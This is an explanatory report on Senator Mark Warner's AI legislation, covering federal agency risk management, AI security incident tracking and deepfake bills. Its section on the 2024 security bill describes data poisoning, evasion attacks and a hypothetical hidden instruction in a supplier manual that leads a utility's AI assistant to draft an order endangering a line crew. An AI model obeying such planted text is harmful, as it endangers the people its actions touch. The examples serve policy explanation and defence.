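# Mark Warner's AI legislation: risk management, AI security and deepfake bills

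## Warner's role and the 2023 bill on federal agencies' use of AI

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has worked on artificial intelligence legislation since 2023. His bills deal with how federal agencies manage AI risks, how the government records security incidents involving AI, the harm AI-generated fakes can do to people and markets, and whether the government should test the most capable models before their release.

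Warner came to AI policy through his work on security. A former telecommunications investor and governor, he entered the Senate in 2009. From 2021 until January 2025 he chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies. He has since been its vice chairman, the senior member from the minority party. He also co-chairs the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus, an informal bipartisan group that cannot advance bills. In April 2023 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to put security first. He raised threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data. That July, after seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, he wrote to President Biden asking him to extend the commitments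 to more companies and to less capable models.

A senator's letters are not legally binding, and neither is a bill until it becomes law. The Senate sends each new bill to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills go no further. If the committee approves a bill, the full Senate can pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, or by a vote, though 60 of the 100 senators must usually agree to hold one. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. Sponsors try to speed up the process with a companion bill, which has matching text and is introduced in the other chamber, or by adding their language to a bill that Congress has to pass, especially the annual defense bill. Bills not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and a sponsor who wants to continue must introduce a new one.

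### The AI Risk Management Framework

Warner's first AI bill of this kind is based on the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. Congress had ordered the framework in the defense bill for fiscal 2021. It is a voluntary guide for any organization, public or private, and it divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

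Suppose an agency that pays benefits wants to buy software that flags suspect claims. To *govern*, it decides who answers for the system, who may switch it off and what to require of the vendor. To *map*, it records what the software is for, whose claims it will score, and what happens to honest people it flags, who may go without money during an investigation. To *measure*, it tests the software on old claims whose outcomes it knows. Say 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It makes 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged claims are honest. To *manage*, the agency acts on that result, perhaps by rejecting the product, having the vendor retrain it, or forbidding staff to stop a payment until a caseworker has read the file. It also keeps checking the error rates after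 launch.

An agency that follows the framework arrives at the figure of 4,900, but the framework sets no limit on it. NIST lets each user decide how much risk is tolerable. That makes sense in a guide for everyone from hospitals to banks, but it is awkward in a rule.

### What the 2023 bill would have required

On November 2, 2023, Warner and Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, numbered S. 3205. Moran was the formal sponsor. *Senators push to give Biden's AI order more teeth*, a Politico story from that week, reported that he had tried and failed to put similar language into the Senate's defense bill earlier in the year. The senators introduced the bill because, as Warner's office put it in *Sens. Warner, Moran Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), many public and private organizations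 supported the framework, but no federal agency had to use it.

The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* would first require NIST to write guidance on how agencies should build the framework into developing, buying and using AI. The guidance would include cybersecurity measures and minimum requirements for "profiles", which are versions of the framework fitted to one setting, such as benefit fraud. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, would then order agencies to follow both the framework and NIST's guidance. Every agency head would have to bring existing AI policies into line. Finally, the council that writes the government's purchasing regulations would add the requirements to the rules for contracts.

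| Duty in S. 3205 | Who | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Review existing standards for testing AI that agencies buy | NIST | 90 days after enactment |
| Start an initiative to lend AI experts to agencies | OMB | 180 days after enactment |
| Issue guidance on using the framework | NIST | 1 year after enactment |
| Study the framework's effect on agencies | Comptroller General | 1 year after enactment |
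| First report to Congress on agencies' compliance | OMB | 1 year after enactment |
| Order agencies to follow the framework | OMB | 180 days after NIST's guidance |
| Write purchasing regulations | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | 1 year after OMB's order |

If every office had taken all the time the bill allowed, the purchasing rules would have arrived two and a half years after enactment. The deadlines were also poorly sequenced, since the first compliance report and the Comptroller General's study could both have been due six months before OMB had to tell agencies to comply.

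Under the bill, a supplier would have had to attest that its AI met NIST's standards before an agency could buy it. Draft contract language would also have required suppliers to take certain actions consistent with the framework and to give "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" so that the government could test the product. The access requirement is stronger because the government would not have had to rely on the vendor's word. A benefits agency, for example, could have tested the product itself on old claims. NIST's director would have defined how much access was appropriate, and NIST would have had to prepare separate profiles for small businesses.

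The bill would have had OMB recruit specialists from several disciplines whom agencies could call on for help with testing. NIST would have convened outside parties to develop voluntary consensus standards for testing, and then had to "monitor and review all" testing of AI that agencies acquire. That is a very large job for an agency that mainly works on measurement and standards, and the bill authorized no money for it. The bill also set no penalty for agencies that fell short, relying instead on OMB's authority and on reports to Congress, at least one every three years after the first.

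The largest exemption would have freed national security systems from the duties to follow the framework. This legal category includes systems used for intelligence, codes and ciphers, military command and weapons, as well as those that handle classified information. Much of the AI at the agencies Warner knew best from the Intelligence Committee could therefore have been exempt, but not their payroll and other routine office systems. The exemption applies only to the subsection on agency use, not to those on purchasing rules, workforce and testing. The text does not make clear whether NIST's review of "all" acquisitions would have included classified ones.

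### Support, and the doubt about a binding guide

Companies that sell to the government were prominent among the bill's supporters. Sen. Jerry Moran's office (2023) published Microsoft's endorsement, and Okta, which sells login and identity software, praised the bill for making the framework legally binding on both agencies and their software vendors. The Enterprise Cloud Coalition, a trade group, expected standard practices to make government AI more reliable. Vendors may also have supported the bill partly because one set of requirements is cheaper to meet than dozens of different ones. Axios, in *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024), reported a broader argument from industry groups and academics that the government would set an example for everyone else by holding its own systems to the framework.

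Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, said in the sponsors' release that agencies use AI for important decisions but often lack the expertise to evaluate what they buy. He valued the bill because it would add expertise and evaluation to purchasing. The R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, judged that the bill could improve the safety and security of AI in government.

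It is unclear whether a flexible guide can work as a rule. Two agencies could buy the same fraud software, go through all four functions and find the same 4,900 false flags, and one could accept them while the other sent the product back. Both would have followed the framework, so an inspector could fault neither, except perhaps for missing paperwork. The engineers' association IEEE-USA backed the bill because mandatory standards would give agencies "a useful checklist", yet NIST had written in the framework that its actions are not a checklist. According to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*, the House's bipartisan task force on AI found in its 2024 report that the framework sets only a "theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document". The task force recommended more voluntary guidance, such as a profile for specific federal systems.

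In response, Moran said that private companies were already using the guidelines, and Warner called them reasonable. The sponsors' better answer is in the bill's text, which would have required NIST to write standards and minimum requirements for profiles before agencies had to apply the framework. A good profile for benefit fraud could specify which error rates to test and when a human must step in. This would meet the objection only if NIST set real thresholds in the profiles, and S. 3205 left that choice to NIST.

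An earlier precedent supports both sides. NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and in 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it. Agencies managed the change, but they already had binding NIST security standards with specific controls that an auditor could check one by one. Nobody had written equivalent standards for AI.

### From S. 3205 to H.R. 8819

The Senate bill never advanced beyond the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, on which Warner did not sit. AIP's record of the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists one cosponsor and one action, the introduction. A House companion, H.R. 6936, followed on January 10, 2024. Rep. Ted Lieu's office named two Democrats and two Republicans as its backers in *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024). The House referred it to the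 Oversight and Science committees, and it got no further. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Lieu, a California Democrat, filed a rewritten version of the bill as an amendment to the defense bill in August 2025. In April 2026, he and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included a section on federal AI standards in their wider AI package. On May 14, 2026, Lieu reintroduced the proposal as a standalone bill, H.R. 8819, with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

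The March 2026 draft of the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* keeps the 2023 bill's name but would have NIST write standards, "including minimum requirements", for AI that agencies use or that contractors operate for them. Once NIST's director judged a standard ready for wide adoption, the secretary of commerce would issue it under an existing provision of the U.S. Code that lets the secretary make NIST's standards for federal information systems "compulsory and binding". The government's binding security standards came about the same way, so H.R. 8819 is meant to add the binding AI standards that the 2023 bill lacked. The framework would be the model for these standards, which would have to be consistent with it "to the extent practicable".

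H.R. 8819 has more force than S. 3205, but it would work more slowly and cover less. S. 3205 gave NIST a year, while H.R. 8819 sets no deadline for any standard. Its work on purchasing begins with a study of testing standards, which depends on Congress funding it. The bill drops the supplier attestation, the contract language on access to models and the pool of experts that Narayanan had welcomed. Its one notable addition is a duty to write standards for labeling AI-generated content that agencies produce. National security systems remain exempt, though NIST would study how they manage AI risk to see whether civilian agencies could borrow from them.

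H.R. 8819 went only to the House Science Committee. On August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only introduced, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. The tracker lists no Senate counterpart. Because the tracker is selective, this is weak evidence, but there is no other sign that Warner or Moran reintroduced their bill. Warner's later proposals partly overlap with that bill. One, which Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in July, would ban agencies from buying models that can produce sexual abuse images. The similarly named Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 is a separate bill about testing models before release.

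### What OMB and NIST did without a law

The bill lost urgency partly because OMB introduced many of the same requirements itself. Nextgov, in *New bill aims to codify NIST AI risk management in federal procurement* (2023), described S. 3205 as statutory support for President Biden's executive order on AI, which was then three days old. The White House had published draft instructions to agencies the day before the bill was introduced, and OMB finalized them in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to name chief AI officers and, by December 2024, apply minimum practices to any AI that affects people's rights or safety: an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, continued monitoring and human oversight. They had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The memorandum presumed that software for detecting fraud in government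 services affects rights, so the benefits agency in the example would have had to do most of what S. 3205 would have required. A second memorandum that autumn covered purchasing.

M-24-10 was tougher than the bill in one respect, because it required agencies to stop using any covered system that failed to meet its requirements. It also came sooner than the bill's schedule would have allowed. But it did not make the NIST framework compulsory, and a later administration could replace it. The Trump administration did so in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22. These kept chief AI officers, testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight, but applied the practices to a single category of "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply. They dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, so an agency no longer had the same explicit instruction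 to check whether the 4,900 false flags fell mostly on one group of claimants. This supports the case for a statute, but less strongly than the sponsors might have expected, because most of the practices survived a change of party without one.

NIST has mostly added to the framework rather than changed it. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and announced in April 2026 that it was developing another for critical infrastructure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Misinformation was among the risks that Warner and Moran listed in their summary of the 2023 bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill would require federal agencies to use AI risk framework*. H.R. 8819 still cites the 2023 edition by its document number, but adds "or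 any successor document". Under that wording, an administration that rewrote the voluntary framework would also change the model for the binding standards.

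## The 2024 bill to track AI security incidents

Warner's 2023 bill dealt with AI that federal agencies buy and use. On May 1, 2024, he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican and his fellow co-chair of the Cybersecurity Caucus, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 4230), which addressed weaknesses in AI systems wherever people use them. The bill would have changed how the government records those weaknesses and created a public database of incidents in which AI caused harm or could have.

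### Software flaws and AI flaws

The government already supports public records of software flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend US networks, sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each known flaw an identifier. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds analysis, such as a severity score and a list of the product versions that have the flaw.

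This works well when the flaw is a mistake in code. In its coverage of the bill, the security company Duo gave the example of MLflow, a platform that developers use to build machine learning models. In 2023 NIST's database listed a flaw, CVE-2023-6018, that let an attacker run commands on the computer hosting MLflow. A programmer can fix such a flaw by correcting the faulty lines and releasing a new version. Anyone who runs MLflow can then look up the entry, compare version numbers and install the update.

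An attacker could slip a few hundred images into a public dataset used to train a model that looks for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. The model could then learn to pass any bag that carries a certain metal tag. The code would contain no mistake to correct. The developer would have to find and remove the planted images and retrain the model, which might then behave differently in other ways. Other companies may have trained on the same images and have the same problem to varying degrees. An entry in the database would have to name an affected product, but that could be the dataset, the model or every scanner that uses the model.

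The Office of Senator Mark Warner argued in *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024) that the existing records "do not currently reflect" such differences. The sponsors' summary of the bill drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes AI systems as more opaque and harder to test than ordinary software, with failures that are harder to reproduce. The gap is somewhat narrower in cases like the MLflow example, because much of the software around a model is ordinary code that the existing records already cover. They handle flaws in what a model has learned and in how it responds to inputs less well.

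### What S. 4230 would have required

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) begins with definitions. An *AI security vulnerability* is a weakness that a third party could exploit, without authorization, to undermine a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition gives four examples of techniques:

- Data poisoning is the attack in the luggage example.
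- Evasion attacks alter an input so that the model misreads it, for instance with a pattern on a bag that hides a knife from the scanner.
- Privacy-based attacks draw out information about the training data or the model.
- Abuse attacks plant false information in a source the system reads, such as a web page.

An *AI security incident* is an event that increases the risk of a third party extracting information about a system's behavior or characteristics, or makes it easier for a third party to manipulate the system. An *AI safety incident* is an event that increases the risk that a system will cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. A safety incident can happen without an attacker, so if the luggage model missed knives only because its developer had trained it badly, that could be a safety incident, but it would not be a vulnerability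 under the bill or belong in the CVE Program.

Warner's office promised that the new database would include "near miss" events, which could have caused harm but did not. The bill does not use that phrase, but its definitions cover such events because an event only has to increase a risk. The definitions also cover much else. The clause on extracting information lacks the words "without authorization" that limit the definition of a vulnerability, so it could cover anyone who learns something about a chatbot's behavior by asking it a question. NIST would have had to sort serious cases from trivial ones.

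NIST and CISA would each have had 180 days to start updating their procedures for the existing records to include AI vulnerabilities. They would also have had to identify the AI flaws that did not fit and develop another way to handle them. The bill set no date for finishing either job. Within 30 days, NIST would have started reviewing whether the voluntary standards for reporting vulnerabilities worked for AI, and it would then have reported to Congress. If the standards did not work, NIST would have begun revising the reporting process, including a Homeland Security directive on how federal agencies accept reports of flaws from the public. The bill carelessly has NIST's director consult NIST's director on this, where the sponsors probably meant CISA's.

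Another provision concerned the supply chain of a model, meaning the data and labor that go into it. Within 90 days, CISA would have brought together companies and other interested parties, with help from the NSA and NIST, to develop best practices. They would have had to consider:

- remote and foreign workers who label data or rate a model's answers
- poor records of where training data came from
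- large open datasets
- private datasets that contain personal information

An attacker who can edit a public dataset, or get a job labeling it, does not need to break into the developer's network. The resulting practices would have been voluntary for companies.

Finally, the NSA would have had 90 days to establish an AI Security Center. The center would have written guidance on defending against "counter-AI", the bill's term for techniques that extract information about an AI system, or find ways to manipulate it, in order to subvert it or a connected system. The center would also have promoted secure use of AI among defense contractors and managers of national security systems, and coordinated with NIST's AI Safety Institute, which worked on testing advanced models.

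The center's most ambitious task was to run a test-bed, a secure environment in which academic and private researchers could study companies' models at a subsidized price. The NSA could have restricted what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information. Researchers could have tested a model there only if its company agreed. The bill let the NSA offer incentives in contracts, which might have persuaded companies that wanted government business.

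### From a near miss to the public record

Suppose an electric utility uses an AI assistant to read maintenance documents and draft orders for switching power lines on and off. An outsider has hidden text in a supplier's manual, and the text leads the assistant to draft an order that would send current through a line where a crew is working. An engineer notices and cancels the order.

Under S. 4230 this would be a security incident, because an outsider manipulated the system, and also a safety incident, because the crew was in danger. The utility could choose whether to report it to NIST. If it did, NIST would put the account into a standard format and classify it. If the assistant's vendor or an independent researcher reported the same event, NIST would link the accounts under one identifier. NIST's director would then decide whether the incident presented a "material" risk. The bill gave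 priority to incidents that involved critical infrastructure or safety-critical systems, had potentially severe or catastrophic effects on the country, or involved widely used systems. The utility's case would qualify on the first ground alone. NIST would publish an entry that concealed the identity of "those affected" unless they agreed to be named. The weakness in the assistant might also get its own CVE identifier.

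NIST would have had a year to set up the database but no deadline for acting on a report, so another utility could have kept using the same assistant in the meantime. The bill also does not define "those affected". The phrase surely includes the utility and its crew, and perhaps the vendor. If NIST left out the vendor's name, other utilities could not tell from the entry whether they had the same product, but publishing the name would give the vendor less reason to report anything.

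### The aviation model

Warner and Tillis wrote in their summary, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, that incident reporting has "helped create and deepen safety cultures" in industries such as aviation. They did not name a program, but the closest US model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a confidential report. NASA removes the identifying details and shares the account so others can learn from it. Pilots have an incentive to report because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses, generally may not use the report as evidence against them. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will also usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident.

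S. 4230 borrowed some of this. NIST, like NASA, does not regulate the people it would hear from, and the bill promised confidentiality to affected parties. But it offered nothing comparable to the waiver. It did not stop regulators or plaintiffs from using a report against the company that filed it, or protect an employee who reported without the employer's permission. In 2015 Congress had protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats, but the sponsors put no such protection in this bill.

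The database would probably have had some entries, since academics and civil society groups could report what they found and NIST could add incidents from public reports. But those sources mostly capture failures that outsiders can see. Only the utility and perhaps its vendor would know about the canceled switching order, which is the kind of event the industry could learn most from. Without a reward or a legal shield, lawyers at both companies could reasonably advise against reporting it. In this respect, the bill as written compares poorly with aviation.

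A later House version partly corrected this. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (H.R. 9737), dated September 20, 2024, came from Deborah Ross of North Carolina and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats. Ross's office, in *Ross, Beyer Introduce Legislation to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Security, Mitigate Risk Incidents*, called the legislation "bicameral" and credited Warner and Tillis. It is a House companion in that sense, and most of the text matches, but Ross and Beyer made important changes. Their bill would let current and former employees and contractors report incidents, require NIST to keep their identities confidential, and bar employers from punishing them or making them ask permission first. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the secretary of labor and, if no decision came within 180 days, go to court. The House version also dropped danger to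 the environment from the definition of a safety incident.

These protections would have helped the engineer more than the utility, because a company that reported its own near miss would still have had no protection from lawsuits.

### Reactions and what became law

The sponsors' press release included endorsements from IBM, the technology trade group ITI, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger AI safety rules. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's director, argued that developers had much to learn from one another and should start sharing. IBM praised the bill for building on voluntary systems but urged Congress to fund them adequately. IBM had reason for concern, because in February 2024 NIST had sharply cut the number of ordinary software flaws it analyzed, and a backlog was growing. S. 4230 would have given the agency a harder kind of flaw to analyze and a new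 database to run, but it authorized no money for either.

The NSA center was already publishing guidance when Warner and Tillis introduced their bill. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, had announced the center seven months earlier, on September 28, 2023. The Associated Press article *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that it followed an NSA study which identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024) described the NSA's advice that organizations encrypt sensitive data such as model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. S. 4230 would therefore have put an existing office into law and added the test-bed to its work.

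S. 4230 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and never moved again (U.S. Congress, 2024). Warner had another route through the annual bill that authorizes the intelligence agencies' work, which he was responsible for as chairman of the Intelligence Committee. Congress often attaches that bill to the defense bill. On June 12, 2024, six weeks after introducing S. 4230, Warner submitted the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on that year's version, S. 4443. The bill included the NSA center, the changes to the vulnerability records and the voluntary incident database.

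Congress enacted the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* that December as part of the defense act, but kept little of this:

| Provision | S. 4230 | S. 4443 | Intelligence act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center at the NSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance against counter-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test-bed for outside researchers | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI in the CVE Program and NIST's database | Yes | Yes | No |
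| Voluntary incident database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum life for the center | No | No | Three years |

Jurisdiction may have been one obstacle, since NIST falls under the Commerce Committee and the center falls under Warner's own committee. The enacted part changed less than its title, "Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center", suggests. It mainly prevents the NSA from closing the center before December 2027 and requires the agency to explain its reasons to the intelligence committees at least six months before any closure. The bill's definition of counter-AI also became law unchanged.

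The center went on to publish guidance on protecting training data in May 2025 and on AI-driven automation in May 2026. The NSA has since renamed the center the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. According to the NSA, in October 2026 it issued advice with CISA and a NIST center on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. That advice can help a company handle an incident, but it does not create the public record that S. 4230 would have required.

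In the House, Ross had more success with a narrower bill, H.R. 9720, which she introduced on the same day as H.R. 9737 with Beyer and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would have added AI flaws to NIST's database but only required NIST to "study the need for" voluntary incident reporting. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote five days later, CyberScoop (2024) reported, but it did not become law. In June 2026, Ross, Beyer and Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, revived the broader proposal in the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's summary describes a voluntary NIST program and a national database covering AI failures as well as vulnerabilities. That year, Warner reused provisions of S. 4230 in S. 5061, one of his bills on testing models before release. Meanwhile, the wider debate moved toward mandatory reporting deadlines.

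## Bills and statements on deepfakes, 2023 to 2026

Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The software that produces them may work as its developer intended, whereas S. 4230 was mainly about AI systems that fail or come under attack. Warner has sponsored bills on deepfakes that disrupt financial markets and on AI-generated sexual images. He has addressed election deepfakes mostly through letters, hearings and public warnings.

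### Markets and fraud

In May 2023 an AI-generated photo of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral and the stock market dipped, as Warner's office recalled in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026). A forger could profit from a similar drop in one company's shares by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. For example, a forger might sell 100,000 borrowed airline shares at $50, then post a fake recording in which the chief executive grounds the whole fleet. If the price falls to $46 before the airline can deny it, the forger makes $400,000.

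US securities law already bans this scheme. On December 18, 2023, Warner and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who served with him on the Banking Committee, introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (S. 3554) so that regulators would prepare for it and courts would punish it more heavily.

The bill gave its main task to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators to monitor risks to the whole financial system. The council would have had 180 days to report to Congress on the threats from AI, including fake events and impersonations, and on gaps in the regulators' rules. Two congressional committees would then have had 30 days to comment before the council began to act on its own recommendations. FedFin, which analyzes financial policy, observed in *AI Financial Risk, Rules* that the bill would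 press the council to do more than highlight AI as a potential threat. But the bill relied on an existing procedure that lets regulators reject the council's advice if they explain why in writing, so the council could not have forced them to adopt new rules.

Regulators and private firms would also have practiced responding to market disruptions involving AI. In the airline case, an exercise could have tested how quickly the exchange would halt trading and how the airline would convince investors that the recording was fake.

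In *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023), Warner's office promised "treble penalties" for AI-assisted violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The bill itself would have tripled only the maximum civil penalty, and only for violations that use fake or altered media. The airline forger's maximum per violation would have risen from $400,000, the amount of the gain, to $1.2 million, though a court could still have imposed less. The higher maximum would also have had no effect on forgers the SEC could not identify.

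The section on liability would have changed the law more. To prove securities fraud, the SEC must usually show that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless. Traders break the law if they purposely place large orders and then cancel them to move prices in their favor, but intent or recklessness is hard to show when a fund's trading model learns to do this by trial and error, without instruction from anyone at the fund. Under S. 3554, a court would have treated the fund as having the required intent unless it had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent such conduct, such as enforcing written policies. How much this defense protected firms would have depended on how strictly courts interpreted "reasonable steps." The sponsors' press release described users as responsible for everything a model does and did not mention the defense.

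The Banking Committee held hearings in January 2024 but took no recorded vote, and the bill lapsed a year later. LegiScan's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) lists only Warner and Kennedy as sponsors. In a July 2026 floor speech, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), Warner promised to reintroduce the bill "in the coming weeks". He reintroduced it on August 6, again with Kennedy, and the Senate sent the new *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), S. 5358, to the Banking Committee.

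The new version pays more attention to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June, Warner had urged the Treasury Department to develop clearer rules on their use in finance. According to the *FAIRR Act* summary from PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on how brokers, dealers, securities issuers and others govern their AI. The rules would require testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on use. The fund in the example would then have specific duties before anything went wrong, whereas the 2023 bill mostly assigned blame afterward. The sponsors appear to have dropped the triple penalties, since the official record's list of laws that the new bill cites no longer includes the penalty provision.

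Neither version addresses scam calls that imitate a relative's voice, although Warner's office has cited them as a reason to act. Steptoe lists a separate bill on AI impersonation with intent to defraud, from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican.

### Elections

Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. At a Senate Rules Committee meeting that May, Warner worried that voters might be "less protected than we were in 2020", as Klobuchar's office reported in *Senate Committee Passes Three Bills to Safeguard Elections From AI*. The same month he wrote to every company that had signed the Tech Accord, a voluntary agreement to combat deceptive AI in the 2024 elections, and asked what each had done to keep its promises. In September he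 questioned executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft at an Intelligence Committee hearing on foreign threats to the vote.

The damage Warner feared mostly did not happen. PolitiFact found that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in 2024, because people trying to mislead voters still relied largely on older methods such as staged or misdescribed images. Warner accepted this in a letter to 17 technology companies on March 16, 2026, which his office released as *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He wrote that the fakes of 2024, including Russian ones aimed at a vice-presidential candidate, had "largely failed" to meaningfully affect the elections. He now argued that the technology had improved greatly while the federal government had cut back its work against such threats.

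By then American campaigns were openly producing deepfakes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, in November 2025. In March 2026 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading posts that the real Talarico had written.

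The number of such ads grew quickly during the year. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), it counted at least 164 by September 4, with just under $80 million spent on them, and described this as an undercount. By October 11 the project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) cited one count of $187 million spent promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, so the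 totals overstate spending on deepfakes. They also do not measure whether the ads changed any votes.

In his March letter, Warner asked companies that make AI tools to attach visible watermarks and hidden records of origin to what their products generate. He asked social media platforms to check uploads for those signals, and he asked both groups to give impersonated people a way to complain. He conceded that these voluntary measures were "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation". Four days later, in *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), he called the Trump administration's proposals "worse than silent" on AI-powered disinformation and accused the administration of encouraging and using deepfakes itself.

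Yet Warner did not cosponsor the best-known bill to ban election deepfakes. Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), S. 1213. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1213* (2026) listed Chris Coons, Susan Collins and Michael Bennet as the other cosponsors. Warner did not sponsor or cosponsor the previous version, S. 2770, either, although he sat on the Rules Committee when it approved that bill.

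S. 1213 would ban anyone from knowingly distributing a materially deceptive AI-generated image, recording or video of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. The fake must look or sound authentic. It must also either lead a reasonable person to believe that someone said or did something they did not, or give a fundamentally different impression from the original. The bill exempts satire and parody, as well as news coverage that makes clear the material is false or in doubt. It sets no criminal penalty, but the candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and award damages. The candidate would have to prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil suits.

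The Talarico video would be a hard case. The definition covers speech that a person "did not actually exhibit", and although the words were his, he never read them to a camera. A large enough label might still protect the committee, since a reasonable viewer who read it would not think the footage was real.

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, then the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, led the opposition to S. 2770. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that the committee approved the bill 9 to 2 in May 2024, with no Republican in favor. When Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that July, Fischer objected. According to the Congressional Record (2024), she argued that the bill was too broad, could cover ads made with ordinary editing software, and used vague terms that would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She had also complained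 in committee that it would restrict unpaid political speech, which federal campaign finance law had never done.

Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill narrowly to survive in court, and that 18 states had already passed laws on AI in elections. The definition answers the point about editing software fairly well, because correcting the color of a photo would not change what a reasonable person thinks the candidate did. Fischer's point about unpaid speech is harder to answer, because the ban applies to any "person", so a candidate could sue a voter who knowingly shared a fake to help the other side. The voter would probably win if the fake was a joke, but might need a lawyer to prove it.

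A federal judge blocked most of a similar California law in October 2024, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The man who sued had made a parody of Kamala Harris, which Klobuchar had told the Senate her ban would not cover. California's law required a label even on parody, so the ruling does not settle whether S. 1213 would survive a challenge, but it gives Fischer's concern some support.

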